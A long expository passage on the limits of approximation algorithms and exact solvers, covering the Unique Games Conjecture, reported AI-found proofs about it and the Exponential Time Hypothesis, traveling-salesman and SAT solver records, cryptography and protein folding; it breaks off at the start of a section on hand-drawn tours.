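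The vertex cover problem is to leave out as few people as possible so that no two enemies remain. The organizer can repeatedly pick a remaining pair of enemies and leave out both. Any solution must leave out at least one person from each pair picked, so this method leaves out at most twice as many people as necessary. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, give √2 as the best proven lower limit on this factor for efficient algorithms, assuming P ≠ NP.

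For metric traveling salesman, the limit of 123/122 mentioned in the previous section dates from 2015. Chlebík and Chlebíková later raised it to 117/116, and an AI system helped raise it again to 111/110. A fast method that always comes within 1% of the shortest tour is still conceivable, although Christofides' algorithm guarantees only a tour at most about 3/2 times the shortest.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

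Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture because existing methods seemed unable to close gaps such as the one for Max-Cut. It concerns problems in which each constraint involves two variables. An example is a set of dials, each with *p* positions, and a list of statements such as "dial A is 3 positions ahead of dial B". If the dials have seven positions, at most two of the statements "A is 3 ahead of B", "B is 2 ahead of C" and "A is 4 ahead of C" can hold, because the first two put A 5 ahead of C. The problem is called "unique" because the position of one dial in a statement fixes the position of the other.

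If all the statements are compatible, the problem is easy, because we can set one dial anywhere and follow the statements from dial to dial to set the rest. The conjecture is about lists that are almost compatible. It states that for any small ε, there is a number of positions for which it is NP-hard to distinguish lists where some setting satisfies at least 1 − ε of the statements (99% if ε is 1%) from lists where no setting satisfies more than ε of them.

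Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed in the 2000s that 0.878 is the optimal approximation ratio for Max-Cut if this conjecture holds. Their gadget, reviewed in *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (Ghoshal, Huang and colleagues, 2026), replaces each dial with a cluster of nodes, one for every string of *p* bits, and mostly connects nodes whose strings differ in about 84.5% of their bits.

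One way to cut the cluster is to choose a bit position and separate the strings with a 0 there from those with a 1. This cuts 84.5% of the connections, and the chosen position encodes a setting of the dial. Among splits that don't depend much on any single bit, the best one separates strings with mostly 1s from the rest, and it cuts only 74.2%. A large cut of the whole network therefore has to encode compatible settings of the dials, so finding one would mean solving the dial problem.

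The ratio of 74.2% to 84.5% is 0.878. The same two percentages occur at the worst angle for the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, and the gadget reproduces that angle throughout the network.

In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra extended this to all *constraint satisfaction problems*, in which one assigns values to variables to satisfy as many constraints as possible, and each constraint involves a fixed number of variables. If the conjecture is true and P differs from NP, one standard semidefinite relaxation, with suitable rounding, gives the best ratio a fast algorithm can guarantee for every such problem. Heilman points out that the theorem does not give the value of that ratio for a particular problem. He worked it out for Max-3-Cut, which splits the nodes into three groups instead of two. Frieze and Jerrum's algorithm from the 1990s guarantees 0.836, and under the conjecture no fast algorithm can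 guarantee more. Vertex cover isn't a problem of this type, but Khot and Oded Regev showed that the conjecture rules out every constant ratio below 2 for it.

### The claimed proof, and a human result from the same weeks

OpenAI's proof of the conjecture is in a preprint dated 23 September 2026, which the company released on 6 October with several hundred other AI-written manuscripts. The preprint comes with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the axioms.

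The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he was "pretty sure" it was a proof, because of the Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had yet understood it. He quoted first impressions from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and full of confusing citations. Its central device is a new kind of error-correcting code that resembled nothing she knew. She also noted that the release contains direct proofs of the optimal limits for Max-Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems. If those are correct, the limits hold even if the proof of the conjecture has a flaw.

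A Lean check makes an undetected gap in the reasoning very unlikely if someone runs it and confirms that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Xie did not run the Lean code, and noted that OpenAI's catalogue listed the review status of its formalizations as "unchecked".

Specialists remained cautious about the proof in the following weeks. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 22 October 2026) includes a footnote on what would follow "if this proof is correct". A paper by Ghoshal and colleagues dated 10 November still lists the conjecture as an assumption. Neither paper reports an error. The proof is probably right, but few people, if any, could yet explain why it works.

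Fei, Minzer and Wang published their own result at about the same time. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer heard rumors of OpenAI's proof on 11 September and was advised to release any results of his own soon. The three say the mathematical ideas are theirs and that they used ChatGPT only for polishing and proofreading.

They proved a conjecture that Khot had made alongside the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns looser constraints, in which each value of one variable is compatible with four values of the other. It is NP-hard to distinguish instances where all of these constraints can be satisfied at once from instances where almost none can. This can't be true of unique games, because it is easy to recognize when all their constraints can be satisfied.

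The result applies to exam timetabling. Suppose a set of exams can be scheduled in three time slots without clashes. Finding a clash-free timetable with 100 slots, or any other fixed number, is still NP-hard in general. Researchers had previously proved this only for up to five slots.

This consequence requires only that P differs from NP. If OpenAI's proof is correct, the limits of 0.878 for Max-Cut and 2 for vertex cover also require only that assumption. Previously, they required the conjecture as well.

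### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Unique Games proof makes limits on approximation firmer, but the claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would, if correct, remove some. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its refutation on 16 October 2026, and that the company checked it in Lean the next day and announced it on 26 October. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* adds that Anthropic announced a nearly identical result a few hours later, also checked in Lean, and said it had also made its discovery on 16 October.

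Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms for a formula with *n* variables as

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The new exponent is *n* times a factor that shrinks towards zero, which refutes the hypothesis, but the factor shrinks too slowly to help in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) studied a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's method and various improvements on it. He estimates that none of them can beat existing methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

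Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis in 1999, are leading an independent review of OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co reports that the three asked people not to treat their involvement as certification of the proof. They also requested all of OpenAI's raw data, which the company agreed to publish. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but that this bound still refutes the hypothesis.

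The expert review reported in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) was still unfinished on 7 November, but some specialists were no longer waiting for it. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as false. This seems reasonable, because two companies reached the same conclusion separately and each has a machine-checked proof.

All the limits in the table above still hold, because they concern polynomial time and the new algorithms are slower than any polynomial. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was useful for determining how far beyond polynomial time an algorithm has to go. For example, it implies that no exact algorithm for vertex cover can run in time 2^o(*n*), where the exponent is a vanishing share of *n* as *n* grows, but if the refutation is correct, such algorithms exist.

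*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover, independent set and a form of set cover among the problems that would get faster algorithms, but finds no similar speedup for problems whose solution must be connected, such as choosing masts that form a single network. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula takes about *n* log *n* variables, and the extra variables add more running time than the new algorithm saves.

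Even the finer limits mostly need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues propose basing them on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. In its equivalent form for 3-SAT, the hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(*n*^*c*) for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they do not contradict it.

For the shortest tour through *n* points in a plane, the old hypothesis ruled out exact algorithms whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than √*n*. The replacement rules out exponents of *n*^0.49, which is nearly the same. It also preserves some limits on approximation for algorithms that take more than polynomial time. For Max-3-SAT, there is still some constant ratio below 1 that no algorithm can guarantee in time 2^(*n*^0.99). For an agent with enormous computing power, this limit is more relevant than one on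 polynomial-time algorithms, but it rests on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

### Hardness proofs found with AI

AI systems have also improved limits that rest on P ≠ NP alone, mainly by finding better gadgets. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. The programs constructed gadgets for translating Håstad's equations into other problems, and a separate program, the verifier, checked and scored each gadget.

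For the metric traveling salesman problem, a gadget with 12 nodes and 20 connections raised the approximation ratio known to be out of reach from 117/116 to 111/110, or from about 0.86% to 0.91% above the optimum. For Max-4-Cut, which divides the nodes into four groups, the system lowered the ratio known to be out of reach from 0.9883 to 0.987. A lower ratio is better for Max-4-Cut because it is closer to what algorithms can achieve.

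Checking the gadgets was the bottleneck. The gadget for Max-4-Cut has 19 variables with four possible values each, so there are about 275 billion conditions to check. Nagda and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to make the verifier about 10,000 times faster. For the theorem, they confirmed the final gadgets with a simple program that tries every case, rather than relying on the faster verifier.

AlphaEvolve did less well on Max-3-Cut. Its best limit was 0.9649, weaker than the 16/17 (about 0.941) that Austrin, O'Donnell, Tan and Wright had reached with a purpose-built PCP. Ni (2026) then lowered the limit to 27/29 (about 0.931) in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for MAX-3-CUT*. According to Ni, an AI system ran the searches, found the arguments and drafted the paper under his direction.

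Ni's short proof starts from Håstad's equations, whose variables take the values 0, 1 and 2, one for each of the three groups. Each equation specifies the remainder when the sum of three variables is divided by 3. It is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies almost all the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies noticeably more than a third of them.

For equations that require remainder 0, Ni used a gadget found by AlphaEvolve with 18 connections. All 18 can run between groups if the remainder is 0, and at most 16 can otherwise. For equations that require remainder 1 or 2, he used a smaller gadget with a total weight of 12, of which 11 can run between groups if the remainder is not 0 and 9 if it is. This gadget can't distinguish remainder 1 from remainder 2, but that doesn't help a cheating assignment, because replacing every variable by its negative swaps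 the two remainders and gives another valid assignment, which also satisfies at most about a third of the equations.

If the larger gadget is counted twice, one equation of each kind has a total weight of 36 + 12 + 12 = 60. If almost all the equations hold, the cut is about 36 + 11 + 11 = 58. If no assignment does better than chance, the remainder is 0 a third of the time, and the average cut is 33⅓ + 10⅓ + 10⅓ = 54. The ratio of 54 to 58 is 27/29.

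Ni also proved that no gadget of any size can beat 27/29 with this method of analysis. For Max-4-Cut he reached 45/47 (about 0.957), which moved the limit much further than AlphaEvolve had.

These advances are small compared with what the Unique Games Conjecture implies. Frieze and Jerrum's algorithm guarantees 0.836 for Max-3-Cut, and if OpenAI's proof is correct, the conjecture implies that 0.836 is also the limit, which would make 27/29 obsolete. Nobody has derived a better limit for metric traveling salesman from the conjecture, so AlphaEvolve's 111/110 remains useful there, though it is much closer to 1 than to 3/2.

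### Worst cases, fast algorithms and fixed problems

An inapproximability theorem implies that every fast algorithm fails to find a good approximation on some instances. It doesn't establish how often such instances occur in practice. The hard instances in the proofs are highly artificial, like the map with distances of 1 and 100,000 or the network that repeats the worst angle everywhere.

Max-Cut can be approximated better on some kinds of network. For networks where each node has at most *d* connections, Buhai and colleagues found an algorithm that beats 0.878 by an amount roughly proportional to 1/*d*. They developed its analysis in a long exchange with ChatGPT. But Ghoshal and colleagues showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, 0.878 remains the limit even for networks whose nodes fall into three sets with no connections inside any set, and even if the algorithm is given the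 sets.

Random instances can be difficult too. Nagda and colleagues studied how tight an upper bound a fast method can prove on the largest cut in a random network where each node has four connections. They gave a method that proves a bound of 91.6% of the connections. Under a further conjecture, no fast method can prove a bound below 91.1%, although the largest cut is believed to be smaller than that. This limits proofs of optimality but not the quality of the cuts that an algorithm finds.

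The theorems also apply only to polynomial-time algorithms, and they describe what happens as instances grow without limit. A slow exact method may still be usable on a particular instance, as it was for finding the optimal route through 24,978 places in Sweden. No theorem in this section prevents an agent with more computing power from solving larger instances than its rivals can.

A small change to the problem can remove a limit. The general traveling salesman problem has no constant approximation ratio because the van may visit each town only once. If it may pass through a town again, which few customers would mind, it can take the shortest path between any two towns, even if that path runs through others. These shortest-path distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so Christofides' algorithm finds a route at most 3/2 times as long as the best one.

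The theorems apply equally to human planners and machines, and they don't show which does better or how close either comes to the optimum. A fast heuristic with no guarantee may still find better solutions than every human planner on the instances that arise in practice.

Knapsack supported premise 3 because good solutions to it are easy to find. But on problems like clique, the best human solution may be far below the optimum, and the theorems don't determine how much of that gap a better searcher could close on any particular instance.

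## Why solvers do well on many hard problems, and where they fail

A *solver* is a program that searches for good solutions and tries to prove how good they are. In March 2025 a team finished computing the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no other order of visits would save even a second of the estimated walking time. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right for the brute-force planner described earlier, but solvers don't use brute force.

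### Finding a short tour

Keld Helsgaun's program LKH found the Korean tour by *local search*, which starts from a complete solution and keeps making changes that improve it. Its moves build on a method that Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published in 1973.

Suppose the current tour includes a 10 km leg from A to B. Removing it leaves a path with ends at A and B. The program joins B to a nearby place C, 4 km away. C now has three legs, so the program removes an old one, a 7 km leg to D, which leaves a path from A to D. Closing the tour with the 14 km leg from D to A would make it 1 km longer than the original, so the program repeats the step from D. It joins D to E (5 km) and removes a 6 km leg from E to F. The leg from F back to A is 9 km, so closing the tour here makes it 5 km shorter than the original.

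The program extends such a chain of exchanges only while the legs removed are longer in total than the legs added. This rules out few improvements, because any series of exchanges with a net saving has some starting point from which the running total of savings stays positive.

Local search stops at a tour that none of its moves can shorten, even though a much better tour may exist. Helsgaun therefore runs the program many times and combines the results. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, he had a tour within 0.09% of the optimum an hour after he received the distances. The next day he merged 47 tours into one that was later proved optimal. The proof was finished in March and used about 44 years of processor time.

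### Proving that no tour is shorter

The proof came from Concorde, a program that starts from the relaxation described earlier, in which a route may include fractions of legs. No tour can be shorter than the shortest route the relaxation allows.

In one example, six villages lie on a river, three on each bank. Any two villages on the same bank are 2 km apart, and each village has a partner 1 km away across a bridge. The shortest round trip visits the three villages on one bank, crosses a bridge, visits the other three and crosses back, for a total of 10 km. The relaxation's optimum is 9 km, using all three bridges in full and half of each of the six roads between villages on the same bank.

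No real round trip looks like this, because a van that ends where it began must cross the river an even number of times. A *cutting plane* is an extra rule that every real tour satisfies but the current fractional solution violates. The rule here is that the number of river crossings, plus the number of times the route enters or leaves each pair of partners, must be at least 10. If a tour enters and leaves each pair only once, it must use all three bridges, so it crosses the river at least four times and the total is at least 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10. Otherwise, some pair contributes at least four, and the river and the other two pairs contribute at least two each, which again gives at least 10. The fractional solution's total is only 9. Adding the rule raises the relaxation's optimum to 10 km, which proves that the 10 km tour is the shortest.

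There are far too many possible constraints to list, so the solver adds only those that its current solution violates. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that linear programming can prove that a solution with 10¹⁰ values satisfies more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ constraints and is optimal.

When the solver runs out of useful cuts, it uses *branch and bound*. It splits the tours into those that use a certain leg and those that don't, and computes a new bound for each group. In the river example, splitting on any one road along a bank raises the bound to 10 km in both groups, even without the cutting plane. The solver discards a group once its bound is no better than the best known tour, and splits the others again.

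The Korean proof needed 2,121 such subproblems, while the proof for an earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs needed 557,271. The team had put more effort into cuts and into choosing where to split the Korean problem, but they say they may also have been lucky with this instance.

The same approach works for any *integer program*, a problem of minimizing or maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Airline crew schedules and factory production plans can take this form. A planner can stop the search at any point and keep the best solution so far, with a proven limit on how far it is from optimal.

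### Learning from contradictions

For satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT, the leading programs use *clause learning*. They guess values for variables one at a time and work out which other values each guess forces.

Suppose a solver has guessed values for fifty variables, including *a* and *d*, which it set to true. One clause requires *b* whenever *a* is true, and another requires *c* whenever *b* and *d* are true. A third forbids *a*, *c* and *d* from all being true. The guesses for *a* and *d* therefore lead to a contradiction, whatever the other 48 guesses are. The solver traces the contradiction back to these two guesses and adds a new clause, "not both *a* and *d*". This rules out every assignment in which both are true, including the 2⁴⁸ that differ only in the other guesses. If the clauses learned this way eventually contradict each other without any guesses, they form a proof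 that the formula has no solution.

### How far the methods reach

Researchers have solved several very large traveling salesman instances exactly. The largest in the standard TSPLIB collection, which the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes, came from chip design at Bell Laboratories. Concorde solved it in 2006. The University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* gives a shortest route through 109,399 stars. Processor times for these and the road instances are only roughly comparable, because the computers differed:

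| Places on the tour | Processor time |
|---|---|
| 109,399 stars | 128 days |
| 40,426 shops in Japan | 43 years |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 44 years |
| 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands | 97 years |
| 85,900 points on a chip | 136 years |
| 49,603 historic sites in the United States | 231 years |
| 49,687 pubs in the United Kingdom | 250 years |

Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The star tour has more than twice as many stops as the pub tour but took less than a five-hundredth of the time to solve. The University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* lists a chip instance from 2002 as still open, although it has only 16,928 points. Its best known tour is 12 units, or 0.02%, above the proven lower bound.

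For still larger instances, researchers have to settle for tours they can prove are close to optimal. The World Tour links 1,904,711 towns and other inhabited places. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, Yuichi Nagata found the best known tour on 17 October 2025. It is about 7.5 million kilometers long, 44 meters shorter than the previous record. Given a lower bound from June 2007, it is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour.

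Most of the 3,538 km gap between the record tour and the lower bound is probably due to the bound. The record has fallen by only 192 km since November 2008, and on the Korean and Japanese instances Helsgaun's tours turned out to be optimal. For an instance with 1.33 billion stars, the proven gap is 0.38%. In *1,331,906,450 Stars*, the University of Waterloo team likewise attributes the gap to the bound and expects the tour to be much closer to optimal than that.

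These results contradict premise 2's general claim that no agent can solve large instances exactly. They also suggest that, for tours, very little can be gained over the best software.

### Better algorithms and faster computers

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares old and new solvers for integer programs. It estimates that over two decades, better hardware made solving about 20 times faster and better algorithms made it about 50 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 times. Hardware therefore contributed about 4.3 doublings in speed and algorithms about 5.6.

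The speedup varies enormously between instances. One instance that took 411 seconds on the old system took 0.03 seconds on the new one, mainly because the number of subproblems fell from 687,056 to 915. Koch and colleagues consider the factor of 50 an underestimate, because it excludes instances that the old solvers could not finish. But they point out that one can get almost any factor by choosing the instances and the time limit, and that developers had tuned the new solvers on the standard test problems.

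Estimates over longer periods are much higher. Commercial solvers became 3.5 million times faster between 1990 and 2019, not counting hardware improvements, according to Robert Bixby's figures in *The Mathematics of László Lovász*. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from software between 1991 and 2015 and a roughly 570,000-fold speedup from hardware between 1993 and 2015.

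Bixby's figure corresponds to an improvement of 68% a year, and the factor of 50 to only about 23%. Gurobi, a leading vendor, claims that version 14.0 of its solver improves on version 13.0 by 26%. Progress therefore seems slower than in the 1990s, but it has not stopped.

For satisfiability, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. The table shows how many of 200 instances the best solver in each group finished, with a limit of 15 minutes per instance:

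| | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 | 195 |

On these instances, better algorithms helped slightly more than better hardware over twenty years, and the two together helped far more than either alone. This supports Gwern's objection that agents facing problems in the same complexity class can differ greatly in what they can solve.

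### Heuristics written by language models

Language models can now write parts of solvers, and the results depend heavily on how much human work the models start from. HeuriGym, a 2025 benchmark, gave models nine optimization problems and let them improve their programs using feedback. The best models at the time scored about 0.6 on a combined index of reliability and solution quality, on which expert programs score 1.

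Systems that search over many model-written programs have done better. In VRPAgent (2025), a model writes the problem-specific steps of a search method for routing fleets of vehicles, while people supply the general framework. Its developers report that it found better solutions than handcrafted methods on three kinds of routing problem.

An Nvidia team's SATLUTION (2025) goes further by having agents rewrite entire satisfiability solvers, which contain tens of thousands of lines of code. The agents started from entries to the 2024 SAT Competition and tested their changes on that year's instances. In the team's own tests, the resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on the 2025 instances. This is stronger evidence than a good score on the instances used for development, but the agents were improving some of the best existing solvers rather than inventing a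 method from scratch.

Benchmarks can mislead when developers know the test instances. In late 2025, OptVerse, which Mittelmann calls "the AI code", solved 218 of 240 standard integer programs within two hours each, as many as the conventional solver COPT, and was slightly faster (*Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a 2019 talk updated in March 2026). Mittelmann then reshuffled the rows and columns of each problem, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. COPT solved 219 and OptVerse 210, and OptVerse now took 1.7 times as long. Tuning to the earlier files may explain the gap, though changes to the programs between the tests may also have contributed.

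### Why ordinary instances are easier than the worst

In many real instances, decisions in one part of the problem have little effect on the best decisions elsewhere. On a delivery route, for example, the best order of visits in one suburb depends little on the order in another. Richard Karp used this in the 1970s to show that a near-shortest tour of random points in a square is easy to find. His method divides the square into small cells, finds the best tour in each and joins the tours. The more points each cell contains, the smaller the share of the total length that joining adds.

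The length of the shortest tour is predictable for random instances of this kind. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Euclidean TSP Constant Using Band Crossovers* (2026) cites the known result that the shortest tour of *n* random points in a square of side 1 approaches a constant times √*n* as *n* grows. Nobody knows the constant exactly, but it is about 0.71, so the shortest tour of 10,000 random points in a square kilometer is about 71 km long.

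Logical formulas from practical applications often also have *backdoors*, small sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy to solve once those variables are set correctly. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman studied backdoors in 2003. A logistics problem with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of twelve. Twelve variables have only 4,096 possible settings, although a solver must still find out which twelve to set.

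*Smoothed analysis* offers a more general explanation for some methods. The simplex method, which solves linear relaxations, moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built instances on which it visits every corner, and the number of corners doubles with each variable. In the early 2000s Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that adding a little random noise to the numbers in any instance makes the expected running time of a version of the method polynomial. The bad instances depend on such precise numbers that ordinary measurement error would remove the difficulty.

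Noise makes only some hard problems easy. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that it makes the knapsack problem easy to solve exactly. They also showed that, within a broad class of problems, noise makes a problem easy only if some algorithm solves it quickly when all the numbers are small, as the table method does for knapsack. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2, so noise can't explain why solvers do so well on it. Fichte and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good theoretical understanding of why solvers of this kind work in practice.

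People can also restate a problem until a solver can handle it. Koch and colleagues mention several old integer programs that solvers still can't finish in reasonable time unless someone reformulates them or writes special-purpose code. Because people can choose how to model a problem, solvers' record looks better than it is. Koch and colleagues note that people avoid formulations that current solvers can't handle, so test collections under-represent them.

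### Quadratic assignment

The quadratic assignment problem is to place *n* facilities in *n* locations, such as a hospital's departments in its wings. Each pair of departments contributes the traffic between them times the distance between their locations, and the aim is to minimize the total. Moving one department changes its distance to all the others, so decisions are much less local than in planning a delivery route.

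Solvers reach their limit at tiny sizes. In 2000, Kurt Anstreicher and colleagues solved a well-known instance with 30 facilities using a network of hundreds of computers for about a week, the equivalent of roughly seven years on one workstation. Two decades later, solving an instance with 42 facilities for the first time was still a publishable result.

A standard relaxation of the facility layout problem has a variable for each possible placement of a facility and one for each compatible pair of placements, which makes 249,783,750 variables for 150 facilities. Mittelmann lists it alongside a relaxation for a tour of ten million stars, which has 60,601,996. On the same graphics processor, three of four solvers finished the star relaxation in under ten minutes, but only one finished the relaxation for 150 facilities, in 41 minutes. The result is only a bound, which may be far below the cost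 of any real layout.

Heuristics do much better than exact methods on this problem. They found the best layout for the 30 facilities years before anyone proved it optimal. On larger instances they find layouts that nobody has been able to improve, but the bounds are too weak to show how much better a layout could be.

An instance's structure can still make it easier to solve. In 2012 Matteo Fischetti, Michele Monaci and Domenico Salvagnin solved an instance with 128 facilities in a few seconds on one PC because many of its facilities and locations were interchangeable.

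Results are similarly mixed for integer programs in general. In Mittelmann's latest run, the best listed solver solved all but 21 of the 240 standard instances within two hours each. Koch and colleagues name five instances from a 2003 collection that nobody had solved by 2022 despite considerable effort.

### Random formulas near the threshold

To generate a random 3-SAT formula, pick three variables at random for each clause and negate each with probability 1/2. A given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. With *n* variables and *r* clauses per variable, the expected number of satisfying assignments is therefore

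2ⁿ × (7/8)^(*rn*).

If *r* is above about 5.19, this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so almost all such formulas are unsatisfiable. Experiments and methods from physics put the actual threshold lower, at about 4.27. Below it, almost all large formulas have solutions.

Formulas with few clauses per variable are usually easy because they have many solutions. When there are very many clauses, contradictions appear after a few guesses. The hardest formulas are near the threshold between mostly satisfiable and mostly unsatisfiable formulas, where a solver may set most of the variables before an early wrong guess leads to a contradiction. Clause-learning solvers can handle some industrial formulas with millions of variables, but they struggle to prove random formulas unsatisfiable once these have more than several hundred variables.

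A theorem explains part of this. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables almost always require exponentially long proofs in *resolution*, the rule by which these solvers derive new clauses. A solver can't avoid this by choosing its guesses better and would need a stronger form of reasoning.

The theorem doesn't apply to finding solutions when they exist. In 2002 the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation, which estimates how strongly the clauses constrain each variable and fixes the most constrained first. It found solutions for random formulas with up to a million variables at ratios just below the threshold.

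### Cryptography

Cryptographers need problems that are hard on almost every instance, because someone who can read half of all messages has broken the code. NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee this. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on a version of the knapsack problem. The sender adds up the weights of a secret selection of items and transmits only the total. Recovering the selection from the total is NP-hard in general. But the intended recipient had to be able to read the message, so the weights were a disguised version of an easy list, in which each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise.

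Successful encryption schemes often rely on problems that are probably not NP-hard. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number from a public list of challenges using about 2,700 years of processor time, and common RSA keys have 2,048 bits or more. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

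For some problems, a proof links typical instances to the worst ones. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding the shortest distance between its points is hard when the grid's description is badly skewed. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that a fast method for random instances of one lattice problem would also give approximate solutions to the worst instances of others. The encryption standard that the US government adopted in 2024 to resist quantum computers is based on related problems. The approximations in Ajtai's theorem are too rough for the worst-case problems to be NP-hard, so the security of encryption based on such problems still rests on an unproven assumption.

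No one has proved that any of these schemes is secure, and even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough, because it would concern only the worst case. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA. Still, decades of attacks on well-chosen keys have failed, and a more intelligent agent may get no closer to a solution. Approximation doesn't help the attacker much either, because a nearly correct key is usually worthless.

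However, an attacker can avoid the hard problem. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked. They include intercepting computers in the mail to install bugs, stealing keys, and weakening a standard random-number generator. He concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the things that matter least to a system's security.

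### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists long hoped to predict it from the sequence.

The simplest formal version of protein folding is the HP model, which Ken Dill introduced in 1985. It treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid, each either water-repelling (H) or water-loving (P). The best fold has the most contacts, which are pairs of H beads that are neighbors on the grid but not in the chain. For example, the chain HPPH can fold into a square, which brings its two ends together and scores one contact. In 1998 two groups proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard, one for flat grids and the other for three-dimensional ones.

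Such results seemed to limit what machines could do. Naam's second post lists some important cases of protein folding among exponentially hard problems, as an analogy for designing minds. Others concluded more directly that no computer could reliably predict how proteins fold.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely succeeded in predicting the structures of single proteins. In CASP, a contest to predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published, its median error in placing the protein's backbone was about 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

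AlphaFold is a neural network that predicts how a protein folds without searching all possible folds for the one with the lowest energy. It was trained on most of the roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited in a public database. Its input includes the protein's own sequence and those of related proteins from other species. If mutations at two positions tend to occur together, those positions probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues into a set of coordinates and estimates how reliable each part is.

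The proof that the HP model is NP-hard turned out to be mostly irrelevant to finding the structures of real proteins, which is what biologists wanted. Defenders of the hardness argument could fairly reply that AlphaFold did not solve the problem they had called hard. The HP model is still NP-hard, and one of the five integer programs that Koch and colleagues list as unsolved is a protein-folding model called *protfold*.

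Evolved proteins have to fold, so they are not worst cases of the folding problem. A chain of 100 amino acids with three possible positions each has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, yet many proteins of that length fold within a second. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that they can't find their final shapes by random search. Natural selection favors sequences whose partial folds lead towards the final shape, because a protein that gets stuck is usually useless to the cell or harmful. The sequences in the hardness proofs encode other hard problems, and a real molecule with such a sequence would probably get stuck.

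A protein also doesn't have to reach its most stable fold. Serpins, a family of proteins that includes one that protects the lungs from damage, are active in a shape that is not their most stable. They stay in it because an energy barrier blocks the change to the more stable one.

In its first predictions for human proteins, AlphaFold made confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids. Many of the others are in regions that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold normally predicts one structure even for proteins that switch between several, and it does not show how a protein folds into that structure. It also does not reliably predict whether a single mutation will stop a protein from folding.

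AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. Its success depended on the evolutionary record of mutations in such sequences and on data from decades of experiments, but the formal problem supplies only the protein's own sequence.

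## How close human solutions already are to the best possible

Calculating exactly how much the best human solution could be improved requires knowing the optimum. A proven bound on the optimum gives only an upper limit on the possible improvement, and the true figure may be much smaller.

### Tours drawn by hand

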